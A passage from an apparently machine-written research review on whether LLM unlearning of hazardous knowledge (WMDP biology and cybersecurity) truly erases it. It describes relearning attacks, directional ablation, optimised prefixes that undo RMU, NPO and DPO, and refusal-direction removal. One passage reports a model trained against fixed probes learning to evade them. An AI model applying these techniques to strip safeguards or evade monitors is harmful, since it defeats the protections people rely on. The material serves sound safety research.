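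Feng and colleagues also found that relearning takes fewer examples when the examples are in the same format as the unlearning data. A failed relearning test is therefore hard to interpret, because it might have succeeded with examples in that format.

### What a multiple-choice score measures

The objection that does most damage concerns scoring. Feng and colleagues compared two ways of reading a model's answer to the same question $q$. The usual way shows the model all the options and picks the letter

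$$\arg\max_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\Pr(\ell\mid q,\text{options}).$$

The other leaves out the options and asks which answer text the model finds most probable, averaged over the length of the answer:

$$\arg\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{|a|}\log\Pr(a\mid q).$$

After fine-tuning, unlearned models regained roughly their original accuracy under letter scoring but not under text scoring. The failure under text scoring was clearest for models unlearned with NPO. Similarly, Hu and colleagues could easily get a model unlearned with RMU to pick the right letter again, but couldn't get it to complete sentences with the lost information.

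If a model picks the right option much more often than chance, and neither its training data nor the wording of the options gives the answer away, then its weights contain some information about the answer. But it may be unable to state the answer, let alone use it, just as a person may recognise a name on a list but not recall it unaided. A low score doesn't prove that the information is gone. An RMU model with disrupted activations may choose letters almost at random while the facts remain intact elsewhere in its weights.

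Asking for a letter answer also largely bypasses refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave WMDP questions to two ordinary chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with and without the answer options. When the models had to choose a letter, they almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused to answer in their own words. They were right about as often on those questions as on the rest.

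In Llama, activations for often-refused questions had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in the open format, but only about 0.04 in the letter format, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. Epifantsev and colleagues ablated ten attention heads that promote the answer letters, which raised the probability of a typical opening word of a refusal from under 1% to about 5%. Ablating random heads in the same layers had little effect. So choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing, though the effect was small, and weaker in Qwen.

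They didn't test unlearned models, but their result helps interpret the relearning studies. When an unlearned model scores close to 25% on multiple-choice questions answered by letter, ordinary refusal is unlikely to be the reason, because the format would have bypassed it. A loss of refusal is therefore unlikely to fully explain the later rise in the score. Refusal can affect open-ended answers, however. Hu and colleagues note earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, so a model that answers more freely after relearning may be doing so partly because it refuses less.

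### Which results hold up

Deeb and Roger's result for pretraining knowledge is the hardest to explain as re-teaching, and it doesn't depend on refusal. They scored multiple-choice answers, so they showed only that unlearned models kept enough information to tell right answers from wrong ones. Hu and colleagues' smaller experiments with the Harry Potter text partly address this limitation, because the models produced names and passages without seeing any options. Che and colleagues add that recovery can happen too fast for the model to be relearning the facts.

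The evidence is weaker for particular methods. After RMU, light fine-tuning reliably restores a model's multiple-choice performance, but it isn't clear that it restores the model's ability to state what it unlearned. Deeb and Roger didn't test NPO. Hu and colleagues found that open answers improved greatly after NPO, while Feng and colleagues' text scoring showed no comparable recovery. The two studies measured different things, and the scores for open answers may be too high because the judge rewarded relevance.

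### Methods built to resist relearning

A few methods aim to make unlearning survive later training. One of them, RepNoise, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material so that fine-tuning can recover less of it. Deeb and Roger ran their test on a model supplied by RepNoise's developers. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. A method that only slows relearning can therefore appear to remove knowledge if researchers try just a few settings.

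*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports better results from changing the forget set. According to the paper, shared sentence structure matters more for relearning than topic, which plays a limited part. Hu and colleagues had found that relearning works best with related text, which most researchers took to mean text on the same topic. If every entry in a forget set has the form "Who wrote this book?", a model may learn to fail on questions of that form, and training on harmless questions of the same form could undo all those failures. Varying the structure of the forget texts consistently suppressed this kind of relearning, and it also made forgetting faster and less damaging to the model's other abilities.

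A model that doesn't recover unlearned knowledge when retrained on harmless text with a similar structure may still recover it when retrained on part of the forget set, which is the harder test that Deeb and Roger designed. The finding may also help explain why their own retraining worked so well, since its questions all had the same format as those in the final test. This doesn't weaken their conclusion, because a shared format can only restore access to facts the model still has.

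Developers can avoid the problem by never teaching the model hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering pretraining data to protect open-weight models from tampering. Li and colleagues had pointed out that users could still add hazardous knowledge to such a model by fine-tuning it. But those users would have to find the knowledge and teach it to the model themselves, whereas someone retraining an unlearned model may need only five unrelated examples.

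## Removing directions and fine-tuning compared on the same models

RMU pushes a model's activations towards one fixed random vector whenever the text touches a forbidden subject. If this is how it hides knowledge, researchers should be able to undo it by erasing a direction, without retraining, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal. Several researchers have tried this, and some also fine-tuned the same unlearned models, so the two methods can be compared directly.

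### The "junk" direction in RMU

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024), an informal note on a few days' work, compares Zephyr-7B with a version that Li and colleagues had trained with RMU to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. On the same hazardous questions, the two models' activations began to differ sharply at layer 8, the layer where RMU's loss was applied. The RMU model's activation vectors were also unusually long there. Arditi and Chughtai describe this as flooding the residual stream with "junk", a large vector that carries no information and makes the model incoherent.

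They used difference-in-means to locate the junk. They gave the original model and the RMU model the same hazardous prompts, then subtracted the original model's average activation from the RMU model's. The refusal direction, by contrast, came from giving one model two kinds of request. The subtraction produced one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity, and they erased both throughout the network.

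After the removal, the RMU model wrote sensible sentences again. When asked about an instruction mode in ARM processors, it had previously produced disconnected words and blank lines. Now it gave a coherent description, though not the same one as the original model. On the WMDP questions, the removal recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity.

Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU works at two levels. The shallow part is the junk, which is easy to remove, and the deeper part is whatever still keeps the model from recovering the remaining answers once the junk is gone. They suggested that the deeper part arises because RMU's training changes what certain MLP neurons write but not what makes them fire, so neurons that used to help with hazardous questions may now write junk instead. Suppose a neuron used to write $(2,0)$, where the first coordinate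 favours the right answer and the second is the junk direction, and RMU changed this to $(0.5,9)$. Erasing the junk leaves $(0.5,0)$, so three-quarters of the neuron's original help is still missing. Their preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

In the discussion below the note, one of RMU's developers wondered whether to call RMU unlearning or a robust kind of refusal. One of the note's authors replied that refusal is like a classifier in front of the model that leaves the capability intact, while unlearning is an attempt to remove the capability itself. By that description, the shallow part of RMU is closer to refusal, since it detects a subject and then blocks the answer.

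### Two ways of undoing three kinds of training

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) made a larger comparison, using the same RMU model and two versions of Zephyr-7B that they had trained themselves. They trained one with NPO, along with training on material it was meant to retain. They trained the other with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply in a pair over the other. The preferred reply to a hazardous question was a refusal and the rejected reply was the right answer, so DPO served as the example of ordinary safety training.

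Łucki and colleagues tried to recover the answers by removing directions and by fine-tuning. For the removal, they compared each trained model with the original on hazardous questions, as Arditi and Chughtai had, but computed and erased a separate direction at each layer. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology, where the original model scored 64.4%. Brackets show the share of the gap recovered, calculated from these scores.

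| Training | Before recovery | Directions removed | Fine-tuned on 5 forget-set examples | Fine-tuned on 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% (101%) | 62.4% (94%) | 61.6% (92%) |
| NPO | 29.5% | 45.1% (45%) | 47.4% (51%) | 52.7% (66%) |
| DPO | 27.9% | 50.7% (62%) | 57.3% (81%) | 57.0% (80%) |

(Feng and colleagues attribute the 62.4% to retain-set examples, but Łucki and colleagues give it as a result for the forget set. The difference hardly matters for RMU, since ten retain-set examples did almost as well.)

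Removing directions undid an unlearning method most completely, recovering more of the gap than it did after refusal training. Fine-tuning, which researchers usually associate with the return of knowledge, also undid the refusal training well. These results don't fit a simple contrast in which refusal depends on one direction and knowledge survives because the network has spare routes. With both RMU and DPO, training had added something that blocked answers the model could still produce.

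The RMU result also weakens the case for the "deeper" part of the loss that Arditi and Chughtai described. Łucki and colleagues report that erasing a single direction at all layers raised biology accuracy to 54.2%, recovering 70% of the gap, close to the earlier 71%. Erasing a different direction at each layer recovered all of it. In cybersecurity, where the original model scored 42.6% and the RMU model 27.7%, the per-layer method reached 41.6%, recovering 93% of the gap instead of 45%. Most of the apparently deeper loss therefore seems to have come from removing the junk imperfectly. Some neurons may still have lost their old function, but the model could evidently choose the right answer letters without them.

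The directions themselves probably did not supply the answers. Łucki and colleagues used the same directions for every question, and the recovery in biology was more than 400 additional right answers. They computed the directions as averages over other questions, which a language model had written from the forget texts, and did not adjust them to raise the test score.

### The help that the original model gave

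The per-layer method had two advantages over the original refusal experiment. It could erase dozens of directions rather than one, and the model from before the unlearning was available as a reference for what the activations should look like. Someone examining a model for an unknown trait would normally not have an earlier copy like this.

Łucki and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the trained models. They replaced the original model's activations with each trained model's own activations on harmless text, either Wikipedia articles or general knowledge questions. The better of these two choices gave 54.6% for RMU, 49.4% for NPO and 56.1% for DPO, or 72%, 57% and 77% of the gap. Refusal training was now slightly easier to undo than RMU. The difference is too small to mean much, since the paper's two figures for DPO with the original model's help, 50.7% and 56.1%, differ by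 about as much. RMU's complete recovery clearly depended on the original model, but most of the recovery was possible without it.

The number of directions mattered less for RMU than for NPO or DPO. Erasing directions at layers 5, 6 and 7, the layers that RMU had trained, was enough to restore everything, and erasing the direction at layer 7 alone gave 56.7%, which closed 78% of the gap. After NPO or DPO, erasing the direction at the best single layer gave only about 38%. Łucki and colleagues infer that every layer can detect dangerous questions to some extent. Another explanation is that later layers wrote the signal back after it was erased at one layer, which is why Arditi and colleagues had to remove the refusal direction everywhere. To separate these explanations, someone would have to erase one direction from all layers of the DPO model, and the results reported for that model don't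 include this test.

The method also damaged the NPO models. It lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 52.1% to 45.6%, and to 25.6%, about the level of guessing, in the version trained to unlearn cybersecurity. The directions that separate an NPO model from its original evidently overlap with activity the model needs for other tasks. NPO's low recovery after ablation is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge was gone, because an intervention that breaks the model will not reveal knowledge that remains in it.

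After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the retain set, all three models fully recovered their performance on the hazardous questions. Łucki and colleagues saw "signs of deep unlearning" in NPO because it resisted each method better than RMU did, but this recovery suggests that its knowledge was still present and only harder to reach. Directional ablation works only if a few directions account for the block, whereas fine-tuning can work whatever form the block takes. A failed ablation is therefore much weaker evidence of erasure than a failed attempt at relearning.

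### Why DPO is not a pure case of refusal

The comparison between unlearning and refusal is less clean than the labels suggest, because NPO and DPO train models in closely related ways. For a hazardous question, let $r$ be the ratio of the right answer's current probability to its original probability, and let $w$ be the same ratio for the refusal. The two losses for one example are then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=\frac1\beta\log\left(1+\left(\frac{r}{w}\right)^{\beta}\right),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac2\beta\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right).$$

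If the refusal's probability stays the same, $w=1$ and the losses differ only by a constant factor. DPO differs mainly in that it can also reduce its loss by making refusal more likely.

If $\beta=1$ and training halves the right answer's probability, from 0.6 to 0.3, while raising the refusal's from 0.001 to 0.5, then $r=0.5$ and $w=500$. DPO's loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.001, so the example has almost no further effect on the model. NPO's loss falls only from 1.39 to 0.81, and training continues to lower the answer's probability. DPO can therefore nearly stop changing the model while the right answer is still a likely reply, which may be why its effects were easier to undo.

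However, the DPO model must have learned more than to refuse. The test compares only the four answer letters, so moving probability from them to a refusal would not change their ranking or the score. The score fell to 27.9%, so training must have changed the ranking too. The model could have learned this from the training questions, which were multiple-choice with the right option as the rejected reply. It was also trained to refuse on particular subjects rather than to refuse harmful requests in general, so it may not resemble the chat models in which Arditi and colleagues found a single direction.

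### Absent from the activations, present in the weights

Łucki and colleagues also looked for the answers inside the models without intervening. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream partway through the network directly into token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. In the original model, this revealed the right answers from about layer 19. At the best layer of each trained model, its accuracy was 48.2% after DPO, 38.6% after NPO and 31.8% after RMU.

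By this measure RMU had removed the knowledge most thoroughly, yet it was the method that ablation reversed completely. Both results occur because RMU disrupts activations in layers 5 to 7, long before the original model would have arrived at an answer, so the later layers never receive the input they need. The answers don't appear in the activations because the model doesn't compute them, although it still has the weights to do so. Deeb and Roger had warned of this possibility.

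Changing the input can also stop the block from working. Łucki and colleagues optimised a text prefix on six questions that the original model answered correctly and the RMU model didn't. The prefix raised the RMU model's accuracy on the whole biology test from 29.9% to 53.9%. Prefixes found the same way raised the NPO model to 46.0% and the DPO model to 49.0%. A prefix tuned on six questions can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of others, so this is much better evidence of retained knowledge than Cui and colleagues' biology test. But with such a prefix, the model's written replies were often wrong and overconfident, even when it could hold a conversation again.

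### Other unlearning methods that act through directions

RMU chooses its target vector at random, but the method also works with a direction that already has a function in the model. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used the refusal direction for this kind of unlearning. When the training added the direction, the models refused even harmless instructions, and when it ablated the direction, they stopped refusing harmful ones. Unlearning can therefore also alter refusal if it acts along the refusal direction.

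LUNAR, another method, retrains one MLP matrix to redirect activations towards those that produce replies such as "I don't know". An informal test in 2026 found that the change to the matrix was almost rank one, meaning that it wrote almost entirely along a single direction. In the same test, removing that direction restored every answer on a synthetic benchmark of legal contracts.

### Six unlearned versions of Llama

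Much of this evidence comes from one RMU version of one 2023 model. In 2026, a researcher ran a small informal test on six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, each made with a different method. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology, and the six versions scored between 26.4% and about 35%.

The simplest connection between the two findings would be that unlearned models know the answers but refuse to give them. If so, ablating the ordinary refusal direction should raise their WMDP accuracy, so this was tested first. Only one of the six models, unlearned with an RMU variant called ILU-RMU, allowed a proper test. Ablation reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its WMDP accuracy didn't improve, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out gains of more than 1.4 percentage points. The other five wrote too incoherently, had already stopped refusing, or had no direction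 whose removal cleanly ended refusal.

This shows that refusal along that direction wasn't responsible for the model's low score. It shows less about refusal in ordinary use, because multiple-choice questions rarely provoke refusals. When Epifantsev and colleagues removed the refusal direction from ordinary chat models answering WMDP questions by letter, the probabilities of the letters hardly changed. So the ablation would probably have made no difference to ILU-RMU's score even if refusal had kept the model from giving some answers in its own words. A test with open-ended questions would be more informative.

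The researcher then used the approach of Arditi and Chughtai, erasing directions that separated each unlearned model from the original on text from the forget set. This recovered 57% of the gap for RMU and 61% for ILU-RMU. Erasing random directions, or a control direction built the same way, produced no significant recovery, and general knowledge scores stayed level. Removing the refusal direction from the same ILU-RMU model had produced no gain, so an unlearned model can have one removable direction for refusal and another that blocks knowledge.

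Finally, the researcher fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with no biology. The shares of the gap that fine-tuning recovered are calculated from the scores before and after it.

| Method | Gap recovered by removing directions | Gap recovered by arithmetic training | Difficulty in interpreting the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 57% | 92% | Some regained answers had unsound reasoning |
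| ILU-RMU | 61% | 61% | Some regained answers had unsound reasoning |
| NPO | 64% | 48% | The model wrote incoherent text |
| NPO-ILU | None confirmed | 37% | The model wrote incoherent text |
| Gradient difference | None confirmed | 59% | General knowledge scores also rose sharply |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 14% | The model had weak general knowledge scores |

The gradient difference result shows how a higher WMDP score can mislead. Before fine-tuning on arithmetic, this model scored 24.9% on MMLU, no better than guessing, and afterwards it scored 54.7%. The training had restored its general ability to answer multiple-choice questions, so the higher WMDP score is weak evidence that the unlearning had hidden biology knowledge in particular.

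IDK-AP is the case where neither method recovered much. It may have removed more knowledge, or its block may have been harder to undo with the interventions tried. The model scored only 47.3% on MMLU before fine-tuning and even lower afterwards, so damage to the model could also explain part of the result.

### Whether the regained answers are any good

Choosing the right letter shows little on its own, so the researcher also had the RMU and ILU-RMU models write explanations for questions where removing the directions had changed their answers. The explanation supported the correct answer in 40% of the sampled cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In the rest, it either gave no support for the choice or contradicted it.

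These percentages somewhat understate the recovery. On questions that the models answered correctly both before and after the removal, the explanations were sound only 63% of the time for RMU and 60% for ILU-RMU. Contradictions were also much more common in both groups than in the original Llama (about 7%). Some of the poor reasoning must therefore come from general damage from unlearning that the ablation did not repair, rather than from a lack of knowledge behind the particular answers.

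The samples were small, classifying the explanations involved judgement, and a similar check after fine-tuning was smaller still. But the result agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that letter scores can recover much more than a model's ability to produce the answer. The 101% recovery that Łucki and colleagues obtained for RMU measures letter choices, so it doesn't prove that every lost ability returned in full.

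### Losing French without forgetting it

The experiments above uncover knowledge by removing what blocks it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* instead deleted a feature and tested what the model lost. It used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature specific to French in Gemma 3, a language model from Google. Suppressing this one feature stopped the model from producing French, but the model could still understand French, and its MMLU score was unaffected.

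A test limited to writing French would have suggested that the model's knowledge of the language was gone. The paper concludes that interventions of this kind change what a model tends to output rather than the knowledge stored in it. This is much like the separation Zhao and colleagues found between recognising harm and refusing.

Intact comprehension shows that the model hadn't lost French altogether, but it doesn't show whether the ability to write French was also still there and only blocked by suppressing the feature. A person may understand a language without being able to speak it, and the parts of a network that produce French may differ from those that interpret it. A more direct test would be to fine-tune the edited model on text in other languages and check whether it writes French again.

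Deleting features doesn't always suppress even the outward signs of knowledge. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that setting biology features to zero was ineffective at making a model fail biology questions, and that the features had to be set to negative values. A feature may be necessary for choosing to write in French even if no comparable feature is necessary for answering biology questions.

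### Does refusal return after ablation?

To test whether refusal returns as unlearned knowledge does, one could remove the refusal direction from a model's weights, fine-tune the model on harmless text that contains no refusals, and check whether it refuses harmful requests again. No one appears to have published this experiment. Without it, the claim that knowledge returns but refusal does not has experimental support only for the part about knowledge.

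Fine-tuning on harmless data tends to bring back unlearned knowledge, but it is unclear whether it would also restore refusal in a model whose refusal direction has been removed. It might instead weaken whatever refusal remains, since earlier work cited by Łucki and colleagues found that such fine-tuning often weakens refusal in ordinary chat models. But a model without its refusal direction still seems to recognise harm, and a small change in the weights might be enough to connect that recognition to refusing again.

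Some related experiments have restored refusal, but with training aimed at doing so. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studied models that had lost much of their refusal behaviour through fine-tuning on harmless data rather than through ablation. Training on 50 examples of safe behaviour restored it, even after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. The paper also tested starting the models' replies with an apology, without any retraining. This reduced the rate of harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

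The paper infers that the internal representations needed for safety survived and that only their connection to the output broke. The small number of examples supports this better than the apology does, because in ordinary text a reply that begins with "I'm sorry" is most likely to continue as a refusal. A model might complete that refusal even if it no longer had any tendency to refuse on its own.

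*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started with a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal direction had been removed. It trained the model against probes, small classifiers that looked for signs of harmfulness in the model's activations as it wrote. When the probes stayed fixed, the model learned to evade them and kept complying with harmful requests. When the researchers kept updating the probes, the model's replies became much less harmful, but it still rarely refused. Instead, it often reinterpreted the request. When asked how to make a bomb, for example, it said the word could mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

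If an intact refusal mechanism had been easy to reconnect, refusing would have been a natural way for the model to score well on the probes. The model found another way, which is weak evidence against such a mechanism. The evidence is weak because the probes were trained to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones, not to reward refusals, and part of the training kept the model close to its non-refusing starting point on ordinary instructions. The experiment shows that safer behaviour can return in a different form, which someone counting only refusals would miss.

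Training can also create a new refusal mechanism while the old one is disabled. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that ablates every refusal direction found so far and trains the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. The model has to develop a refusal mechanism outside those directions, and repeating the procedure can add more. The procedure creates this redundancy deliberately, so it can't show that the original model had a spare mechanism.

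A proper test of whether refusal returns would therefore need to fine-tune the ablated model on harmless data with no examples of refusal, and compare it with a model that had never had refusal training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found that base models already refuse many harmful requests, and fine-tuning any model to converse might strengthen that tendency. There would be good evidence that some of the ablated model's earlier refusal training had survived only if it regained refusal faster than the comparison model developed it.

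## Why the knowledge was still recoverable

Comparing a model that lost something with one that never had it also helps explain why unlearned knowledge comes back. At least five explanations are possible, and more than one could apply to the same model.

Unlearning may have left the stored fact intact and only blocked the model from expressing it, or weakened the fact so slightly that almost any further training would strengthen it again. The model may have stored the fact in several places, and unlearning may have changed only some of them. The model may have lost the fact completely and then inferred it from its remaining knowledge or from the new training data. Or the new data may have had the same form as the forgotten text, so that training on that form also restored the content.

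| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| A block hides an intact store | Answers return when someone removes or bypasses the block, without training |
| The weights barely moved | The edit is small, and relearning moves the weights back the way they came |
| Other stores survived | Relearned answers depend on different parts of the network from the original answers |
| The model infers the answer | A model that never learned the fact does as well after the same training |
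| The data share a form with the forgotten text | Text about something else restores the fact if it has the right form, but not otherwise |

It is hard to tell whether unlearning blocks knowledge or weakens it, because the block may be only a slight change to some weights. A similarity in form between the training data and a fact could explain which data bring the fact back, but not where the fact comes from.

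After RMU, erasing directions brought most of the answers back without any retraining, so much of the recovered knowledge had clearly been blocked rather than removed. The cause of the recovery is less clear for methods such as gradient ascent and NPO.

### Whether the model infers the answers

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* tests directly whether a model could infer the forgotten names from the retraining data. The researchers took a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned about all 200 invented authors in TOFU and made it unlearn ten of them. When they retrained it on questions about other authors, it began to produce the forgotten names again. A model that had never learned about those ten authors produced none of the names after the same retraining, even after 47 steps.

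Feng and colleagues had found that some TOFU questions help a model answer others, but they used multiple-choice questions. Here the model had to write an author's full name, which is much harder to guess.

For knowledge from pretraining, the same comparison needs a model trained from scratch without that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, either with all the documents or after filtering out those related to hazardous biology. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text left their scores on biology questions unchanged. The paper also applied circuit breaking, a method that redirects activations on harmful text, to the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on the same Wikipedia text quickly undid it. So the text restored answers the unfiltered model had already learned, rather than supplying them or teaching the model to guess them.

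Better guessing can still inflate a multiple-choice score. On the WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest option scores 46%. *Deep Ignorance* therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested models without showing them any options. When it optimised changes to the filtered models' activations, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but scores without options didn't. A recovery to around 45% may therefore reflect little returned knowledge. The rise to over 60% after RMU is too large to come from choosing the longest option alone.

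### Practice with the right form

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* tested whether a question's form or its topic matters more by retraining the unlearned model on one of two sets of questions. The first set was about the ten forgotten authors but never asked for their names. The second asked for other authors' full names, in the same kind of sentence as the forgotten questions. In one comparison, the first set brought back none of the forgotten names after 47 steps, while the second brought back 80% after 23. The exact percentage means little with only ten authors, but the second set worked better after all three unlearning methods tested.

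The explanation seems to lie in how the answers begin. Most of the forgotten answers open with similar words, such as "The full name of the author is", and only then give the name. Every example pushes down the probability of those opening words, whereas each name appears in just a few. The probability of a complete answer is roughly

$$\Pr(\text{answer})=\Pr(\text{opening})\times\Pr(\text{name}\mid\text{opening}).$$

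Suppose the model gives the opening of the answer with probability 0.9, and the name after that opening with probability 0.9, so the full answer has a probability of 0.81. If unlearning lowers the first probability to 0.001 but the second only to 0.8, the full answer's probability falls to 0.0008. Training the model to give that opening for other authors could restore the first probability to 0.9, which would raise the full answer's probability to 0.72 without any training on the name.

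To check this, the team supplied the opening words, and the unlearned model completed the sentence with the right name about 90% of the time. This result favours a block, since the answers came back without retraining. When the team instead unlearned from questions with varied wording, supplying the opening brought back 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none after further steps. Varied wording evidently made the training act on the names too, though it may have hidden them more thoroughly rather than erased them.

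These facts came from fine-tuning and had unusually uniform wording, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary knowledge. The team also tested knowledge from pretraining, using ten trivia questions about Harry Potter. After gradient ascent, training on similar questions about Frodo Baggins or Sherlock Holmes greatly improved the model's answers. Training on passages about Harry Potter hardly helped, even though the passages fully or partly answered five of the ten questions.

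Another experiment is less convincing. The team made a model unlearn a set of biology articles. They then retrained it on sentences from one of the articles, a review of two enzymes, after replacing the key words with irrelevant ones such as "caravans" and "viaducts". After about 24 steps, the model answered questions about the original passage almost as well as before unlearning. Training on nonsense questions that resembled the test questions helped much less. The team attributes the difference to sentence structure, but the altered sentences still named one of the enzymes several times, so they shared some of the article's topic as well as its structure.

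### Networks small enough to read

Nobody can tell from a language model's weights whether it stores a particular fact. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, therefore studied two-layer networks in which the stored knowledge is visible. Each network learned to recognise inputs that satisfy at least one clause from a list, where each clause stands in for one piece of knowledge. One clause might require variables 1, 4, 7 and 9 all to be true. Neurons that detect a clause have large positive weights on its variables, so researchers can read the clause from the first layer.

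The team used three methods to make networks unlearn clauses. Gradient ascent works as it does in language models. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on data without the clause. The team tuned each method so that the network stopped detecting the clause but kept detecting the others.

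They then fine-tuned the networks only on the other clauses and counted a clause as recovered once the network accepted 80% of the inputs that satisfied it. The distance in the table measures the change that unlearning made to the clause's pattern of weights, where 0 means the same pattern and 1 means an unrelated one.

| Method | Distance from original pattern | Recovered, clauses with separate variables | Recovered, clauses with shared variables |
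|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | About 1 | 0% | 6% |

(The distances are for clauses with separate variables. They were similar for the others.)

A network can stop detecting a clause even though its weights keep the clause's pattern. Suppose, for example, a neuron fires when its total input exceeds 3 and has a weight of 1 on each of a clause's four variables. When all four are true, the total is 4 and the neuron fires. If unlearning lowers each weight to 0.7, the total is 2.8 and the neuron doesn't fire. The distance is still 0 because it compares only the relative sizes of the weights. If fine-tuning then raises each weight to 0.8, the total is 3.2 and the neuron detects the clause again, though only a third of the edit has been reversed.

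Kodama and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning moved the weights back along the path of the edit. Let $d_0$ be the difference between the original and unlearned weights for a clause, and $d_f$ the change that fine-tuning made. They split $d_f$ into a part $d_f^{\parallel}$ parallel to $d_0$ and a perpendicular part, and calculated

$$\text{parallel fraction}=\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert d_f\rVert}.$$

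For networks that had unlearned through a task vector, the average was between 0.96 and 1.00 after fine-tuning on unrelated clauses. Changes in random directions would average only about 0.3 to 0.4 with four to eight variables per clause. Kodama and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to restore the original encoding rather than letting the weights drift until the clause happens to work again.

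The measure is weaker evidence than it looks. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so training tends to change their weights by similar amounts. In the example, the edit and the recovery both change all four weights equally, and so would almost any other update that affected the clause. The fraction also has no sign, so a change that moved the weights further from their original values would score just as high.

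The distilled networks provide better evidence. They got the same fine-tuning but almost never recovered the clause, so the data alone can't have supplied it. Even when the data included the missing clause along with the others, they didn't recover it in the time allowed, whereas the other networks needed only about ten rounds. Recovery depended on how much of the original encoding remained in the weights.

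Kodama and colleagues suggest that training on other clauses helps because clauses partly share features, so improving the network on some clauses also repairs the features that the missing one needs. Recovery was indeed more common when clauses shared variables. But over half of the gradient-ascent networks with separate variables never recovered the missing clause, so an almost unchanged pattern of weights doesn't guarantee recovery.

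### Which parts of the representation change

Language models are too large to read this way, but researchers can still measure where unlearning changes their activations. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the activations vary along each. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation between activations on the forget set, and many minor components accounted for the rest.

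Gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but reversed much less of the change along minor components. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate rule for this. If activations have variance $\sigma_k^2$ along component $k$, then after $T$ relearning steps

$$\text{share reversed}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

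where $c$ is a constant. When $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T=3$, relearning has reversed 95% of the change. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, it has reversed only 3% by then, and would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95%. The derivation treats the network as nearly linear, and assumes that the relearning text varies along the same dominant components as the forgotten text.

If unlearning is fragile because it acts on dominant components, forcing it to act on minor ones should make it last longer. Xiao and colleagues tested this with minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with MLP Breaking, an existing method that pushes the MLPs' outputs away from their original directions, and with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates. They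 then ran Deeb and Roger's test. The table gives the unlearned models' accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, alongside the original model's accuracy.

| Forget set | Original model | MLP Breaking | With CIR | With CIR and MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 55.8% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 58.8% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| Events and years | 68.4% | 51.5% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

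Most of the improvement came from CIR. Without it, MCU lowered the cybersecurity figure only from 55.8% to 52.0%. The choice of components also mattered. When the team removed the same number of middle-ranked or random components instead, relearning raised cybersecurity accuracy to about 37%, no better than CIR alone. General knowledge scores hardly changed in any of these runs.

The result fits the finding about opening words. Xiao and colleagues suggest that dominant components carry what many texts have in common, while minor ones carry details of individual texts. Unlearning can therefore stop a model from answering many questions by disrupting what those questions share, while leaving the separate facts mostly intact. Once further training repairs the shared part, the model can answer all the questions again.

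Xiao and colleagues may not have erased the facts, even though accuracy was close to 25% after retraining. RepNoise also seemed to resist relearning until Deeb and Roger tested it more thoroughly.

### Sharp minima

If a few training steps can undo unlearning, the unlearned model must be in a sharp minimum, where small changes to its weights have large effects. Suppose that moving a weight by $\delta$ raises the unlearning loss by $50\delta^2$ in a sharp minimum and by $0.5\delta^2$ in a flat one. Moving the weight by 0.2 then raises the loss by 2 in the sharp minimum but by only 0.02 in the flat one, so the same fine-tuning could restore the unlearned knowledge in one model and leave the other almost unaffected.

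In 2025, Fan and colleagues proposed using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) for unlearning. SAM looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss $L$ low even after the worst possible small change:

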